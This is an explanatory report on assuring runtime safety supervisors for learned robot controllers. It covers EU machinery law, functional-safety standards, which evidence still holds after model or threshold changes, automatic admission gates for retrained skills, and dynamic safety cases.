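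A single accident is just as hard to convert into a rate. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. One event in that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, a range too wide to confirm or refute the estimate.

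Operators could narrow these ranges by recording every hour of operation and every intervention, and by having someone outside the project judge which interventions were necessary. They would also have to record any time when the supervisor was off or had disabled itself, because a crash during that time is still a failure to protect the people on board, even though it may not count as a failure of the supervisor's software.

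## What do standards and regulators require, at approval and after a change?

Service records are still too short to establish a supervisor's failure rate, so approvers have to judge a supervised machine mainly by how engineers designed, analysed and tested it. Binding law usually sets a goal, such as that a machine must not endanger people, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Standards describe methods and are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them, but a manufacturer that departs from them has to justify its own approach. Guidance explains what a regulator's inspectors expect.

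### What the law requires

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies to robots sold in the European Union from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Under the Regulation, software can be a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could work without it. A supervisor sold as a separate module fits this description.

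An independent body must assess a safety component if it uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same rule applies when the manufacturer builds a safety function of this kind into the machine. This rule does not cover a supervisor with fixed, conventional code, even if it supervises a neural network, provided that the network itself performs no safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a learned monitor whose developers froze its network before delivery, because the network no longer evolves.

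The Regulation also requires a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines, meaning that a person watches the machine from a distance and can stop it. An automatic supervisor does not meet this requirement.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a car manufacturer must check before each software update whether the update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. British nuclear site licences similarly require operators to classify each modification by its importance for safety and control it accordingly.

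### Where is separate hardware required?

None of the standards and guidance documents below requires a second processor in every case. They differ in how much evidence a designer needs to omit one.

| Document | Edition | Status | Separate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems in general | Second, 2010 | Voluntary standard | One acceptable means |
| IEC 61511, process plants | Second, 2016 | Voluntary standard | Preferred; separation is required if the process controls do not meet the standard |
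| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Second, 2018 | Voluntary standard | One acceptable means; partitions at the strictest level need hardware support |
| ASTM F3269, runtime assurance in aircraft | 2021, first published in 2017 | Voluntary standard | One acceptable means |
| Safety Assessment Principles, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | 2014, revised in 2020 | Guidance for inspectors | Preferred |

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. If a safety function and an ordinary function share a computer, engineers must develop both to the safety function's level unless they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. Developing a neural network to that level is rarely realistic, so engineers usually have to show independence. They can use a verified partition or a separate processor, and the separate processor leaves fewer shared parts to analyse.

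The standard also limits how much credit a primary controller can earn. If engineers did not develop it as a safety system, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot accepts one serious collision in 100 million hours. Even with the best permitted claim for the primary controller, the supervisor may miss no more than one demand in a thousand:

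$$10^{-5}\ \text{per hour} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is roughly where SIL 3 begins. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries and chemical plants, which usually have a safety controller with its own sensors and valves. If the ordinary process controls do not meet the standard, designers must separate them enough that they cannot compromise the safety function.

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two elements, for example by assigning D to a supervisor and only ordinary quality management to the path planner. This is attractive for a learned planner, but to justify it engineers must address common causes of failure, such as a camera that both elements use, as well as show freedom from interference. Spotorno and colleagues add that fixing a learned component's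 weights does not justify dividing an ASIL either.

At ASIL D, software partitions need support from hardware features or an equivalent. A memory-protection unit on a shared chip may be enough, so even at this level the standard does not require a second chip.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies ASTM F3269 to an aircraft that a neural network steers along a runway. The standard follows the Simplex pattern, with a conventional monitor that engineers certify separately. The paper's monitor runs on board and could move to an FPGA "if necessary". An aviation authority still has to accept the standard as a way to meet its rules.

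The British nuclear principles come closest to requiring separate hardware. They state that a safety system should perform only its safety task, and they favour redundancy, diversity and physical segregation. For computer-based safety systems, inspectors look for evidence that the developers worked to a high standard and for independent checks of the finished product. An operator may argue for another solution, but the Safe-ROS prototype would be hard to defend because of its shared computer and LiDAR. Benjumea and colleagues restrict the Safe-ROS architecture to bounded, structured places with well-defined hazards, and they note that the sector needs independent, diverse and verifiable safety systems.

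### Supervising AI with a function that contains none

IEC 61508 predates the current use of neural networks. ISO/IEC's newer *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The supervisors in Simplex designs belong to the second category. A learned monitor belongs to the first, where developers have the harder task of justifying the network itself.

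TR 5469 has clauses on a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, on switching, and on redundancy. It also allows for some learned components in the safety function. ISO/IEC consider a model compatible with functional safety if it is based on a known scientific relationship and is transparent and sufficiently complete. A braking curve fitted to test data might qualify, but a network that finds pedestrians in images would not qualify on these grounds.

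TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should supply them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, that part will set requirements for the same three uses and will work alongside existing safety standards instead of replacing them. Part 2 gives guidance, and its proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, refers to a safety function based on "conventional technology". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

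IEEE 7009-2024 is a voluntary standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It covers how developers measure and test a system's ability to fail safely. It can therefore help them structure the evidence for a fallback controller, but meeting it does not replace the integrity levels of IEC 61508 or ISO 26262.

In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning, which covered systems that assist a human. A second issue in March 2024 added systems that work in a team with people. Neither issue covers aircraft that fly without human oversight. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

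He and Schumann list the objectives of the 2021 edition that apply to their runway system. The applicant must record the range of inputs the network will meet and give "quantifiable generalization guarantees", meaning limits on how much worse it may perform on new data. The applicant must then decide whether the evidence about training and explainability is sufficient. If it is not, the system needs additional risk mitigation, which a supervisor can provide. The applicant must still meet the other objectives, so this guidance does not go as far as the argument that engineers can ignore how the primary controller works.

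### Which evidence survives a change?

Standards generally require an impact analysis before a change to identify which claims the change affects. The table applies this to three changes to the warehouse robot: a retrained primary model, a different threshold within the approved range, and new logic in the monitor.

| Evidence | New primary model | New threshold | New monitor logic |
|---|---|---|---|
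| No command bypasses the decision module | Check for new connections | Survives | Check the changed connections |
| The supervisor always finishes on time | Survives on separate hardware; test again on a shared chip | Survives if the calculation is the same | Measure again |
| The rule is correct | Survives | Survives if the proof covers the whole range | Renew |
| Brake and sensor tests | Survive in the same operating conditions | Survive if they cover the new value | Survive only for the conditions and accuracy the new rule assumes |
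| Rates of missed and false interventions | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again |

#### A new primary model

The proof of the supervisor's rule still holds after the model is retrained, but the accident rate may rise. Suppose the old model had one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate that may be claimed for it, while the new one drives faster through the aisles and needs a genuine intervention once a week. If the robot runs day and night and the unchanged supervisor still misses one demand in a thousand, collisions occur at about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, 600 times the owner's limit.

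The safety function's classification also changes if it has to act more than once a year. Under IEC 61508, assessors judge a function by its probability of failure per demand up to that rate, and by its dangerous failures per hour above it. A certificate based on rare demands then no longer applies.

Frequent interventions can also weaken the safety evidence for the supervisor. If the new model causes twenty emergency stops per shift instead of one, the brakes wear faster and may no longer achieve the deceleration measured last year. The owner would have to test the brakes more often or use a lower deceleration in the stopping formula.

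Timing can cause problems even when the supervisor runs on a separate computer. Suppose the supervisor rejects any command based on sensor data more than 100 milliseconds old. The old network took 40 milliseconds to produce a command, but the new one takes 110. The supervisor would reject every command and keep the robot stationary, although both programs work as their developers intended.

A supervisor that relies on knowledge of the primary model needs more of its evidence renewed when that model changes. In work by He and Schumann, a monitor chooses between two neural networks for the runway task. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline; the other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor switches to the second network when the first performs badly, and uses the conventional fallback only if neither network is adequate. The switching rules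 come from simulated runs of about three minutes each. A new network would make these rules obsolete, and a thousand runs to replace them would take 50 hours on one simulator. The evidence for the fallback would still hold, but the claim that the monitor picks a safe network would no longer be supported.

#### A new threshold in the approved range

Suppose the robot moves to a rougher floor and the operator raises the collision margin from 1.4 to 1.73 metres, the distance it needs at a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. If engineers proved the stopping rule for decelerations from 1 to 2 metres per second squared, the proof still applies. They still need evidence that the robot can decelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared on the new floor, that the supervisor loaded the right number in the right unit, and that the larger margin does not cause constant stops in narrow aisles.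 ISO 26262 treats such values as calibration data, which need a specified range and their own verification.

An approved range has to cover combinations of values. A speed limit of 2 metres per second and a margin of 1.4 metres may each be acceptable, but together they are unsafe on the wet floor, where the robot needs 2.4 metres. Separate lists of permitted speeds and margins would let an operator choose that pair.

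Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw and planned is not a "substantial modification". Anyone who makes an unplanned change takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires certain kinds of new protective measures. Preparing and documenting a range of changes in advance therefore has legal as well as technical value.

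The evidence for a threshold can also become outdated without anyone changing the threshold. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, if the surroundings drift away from the data that engineers used to calibrate a threshold, the system may still operate safely, but the calibration no longer supports the threshold. A fixed braking formula is less vulnerable to this drift, although it also depends on measured friction.

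#### New monitor logic

If engineers load a new rule for an icy cold-storage warehouse, the evidence about power supplies, isolation and the loading mechanism remains useful, but they have to repeat the steps from the requirement to the running code. These include the proof, the analysis of the longest run time and the test of whether the machine can recover when the new rule takes over. Before they give the new rule any authority, they can run it beside the old monitor and examine every case where the two disagree.

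Modular design limits how much work engineers must repeat after a change only if the modules are separate. Spotorno and colleagues propose that engineers adding a local model leave the existing ones unchanged but retest the parts that choose among the models and detect gaps between them. Engineers also have to look for new common causes of failure. For example, if the robot's new cold-store rule uses the same floor sensor as its wet-floor rule, ice on the sensor could make both rules wrong.

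The IEC 61508 tables mark "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The term means moving functions to other computing resources after an internal fault, as in the Dynamic Simplex Architecture. It does not cover choosing between two verified speed limits. Engineers may still use dynamic reconfiguration, but they have to justify it to an assessor.

### Admission tests for updated skills

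A company that retrains a robot every week cannot repeat every test by hand. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what an automatic admission test would catch and what downsides it would have. They worked entirely in simulation, mostly with a two-armed robot putting a peg in a hole.

In each of 13 rounds of training, their *promotion gate* ran the new version and the installed one in 30 fresh trials each. It admitted the new version only if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, stayed within 10 per cent of the installed version's. In three of the rounds, the team damaged the new version by adding random noise to its networks. They ran the whole process from four random starting points, which produced 12 damaged versions in total.

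The gate rejected all 12 versions with added noise. Qin and colleagues warn that this was nearly certain because they had chosen enough noise to reduce the reward by 16 to 36 per cent. Even if the 12 cases had been independent, the result would show only that the miss rate was below about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and only for damage of that size. The gate also rejected 22.5 per cent of the versions without added noise. The share was zero for two starting points, and 40 and 50 per cent for the other two. Some of the rejected versions may really have been worse, so the team does not call these rejections false.

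Qin and colleagues compared the gate with *rollback*, which installs every version and restores the previous one if performance drops more than 15 per cent below its recent level. Rollback caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never restored an earlier version unnecessarily. It missed all three damaged versions from one starting point because their performance drops stayed within the 15 per cent tolerance. Rollback acts only after the robot has run a bad version, so it can support a gate but not replace one where a single failure could injure somebody.

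Small losses can accumulate under either method. The gate compares each candidate with the version in use, so five successive updates that each cut reward by 10 per cent would all pass, leaving 59 per cent of the original reward. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed, approved version would prevent this.

Reward is also the wrong measure for deciding whether a supervised robot is still safe. A new version could earn the same reward but need the supervisor three times as often. If the intervention rate rose from one trial in 100 to three in 100, a test of 30 trials would have a 40 per cent chance of showing no interventions. A safety gate would need many more trials, or trials chosen to bring the robot close to its limits.

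The same study shows that the share of violations removed can be misleading when used alone to test new monitor logic. The team's safety filter removed 98 to 100 per cent of rule violations in the five one-armed tasks, but the forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace, and the filter replaced the robot's whole command with zero in almost every step. On the two-armed task, it discarded 75 per cent of commands but removed only 35 per cent of violations, because it monitored only one arm.

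With the filter on, the robot completed none of the six tasks. The discarded commands are much clearer evidence of the fault than this result, because even without the filter the robot never completed five of the tasks and completed the sixth only once in 50 attempts. Qin and colleagues recommend checking that the filter lets a known good movement through and that the position it receives matches the robot's actual position. These checks would have exposed their errors, and an earlier run had failed the second one. Both would be easy to repeat after every change to a monitor.

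### Safety cases that change during operation

Proposed changes trigger an impact analysis, but unplanned changes in floors, brakes or traffic do not. After such changes, the safety case, which is the argument that the system is safe, may rest on assumptions that are no longer true. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) explains that ISO 26262 requires a safety case for road vehicles and that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, prescribes what one should contain. A *dynamic safety case* links the claims in that argument to measurements from the machine in service, so that engineers learn when a claim is no longer supported. The idea goes back to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, which used an example from aviation.

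*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, uses the safety argument to decide what to measure. For each claim in the argument, engineers ask what could make it false during operation and how to detect that. The claim that the robot stops within 1.4 metres could fail because of worn brakes, a slippery floor or slow communication. It is therefore worth recording braking deceleration and message delay, but not the number of parcels delivered.

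In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to collaborative robots (cobots), which work next to people. They base the structure of the safety argument on cobot standards and look for *safety performance indicators*, measurements derived from the safety case that are meaningful during operation. They examine whether engineers can monitor an assumption, assess how a measurement affects the argument, and update the case accordingly. The methods differ for force limits, speed limits and hand-guiding, in which a person moves the arm directly. For example, a force limit could depend on the accuracy of a force sensor, and a speed limit on how quickly the arm stops with its current load.

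The trigger for a review can be a limit on a single measurement or on an estimate that combines many. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use measurements from an autonomous taxiing system to revise the estimated risk of operating it. A simple version for the robot could work as follows. Before deployment, engineers expect one intervention per 100 hours and give that estimate the weight of two interventions in 200 hours. In the first 100 hours of service, they count six. The revised estimate is

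$$\frac{2+6}{200+100} = \frac{8}{300}$$

or one intervention every 37.5 hours. If the safety case assumes no more than one every 50 hours, the result triggers a review. Meanwhile, the supervisor can switch to a stricter verified mode, because the review may take days.

A single rate hides how much evidence supports it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of logic that keeps belief, disbelief and uncertainty apart. In its usual form, $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations give

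$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

where $b$ is belief, $d$ disbelief and $u$ uncertainty. Eight good brake tests out of ten leave an uncertainty of 0.17, while 80 out of 100 leave 0.02. Engineers might respond to the first result with more tests and to the second by repairing the brakes.

These calculations are reliable only if the argument behind them is sound. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) criticises earlier methods because they update safety arguments without a strong connection to the proofs made during design. If the robot's message delay exceeds the value assumed in its stopping proof, the safety case should identify that proof as invalid, not just slightly lower the overall confidence score. Monitoring also cannot reveal a hazard that no claim mentions, such as the stairs that both development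 teams forgot.

Buysse and colleagues write that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. They offer reusable argument patterns and propose adding a *digital twin*, a simulation that follows the real robot, to test situations the robot has not yet met. A dynamic safety case has no special legal standing. An operator can restrict the machine at once when the case shows that a claim has failed, but no one may use favourable data to relax a limit beyond what the manufacturer or regulator has approved.
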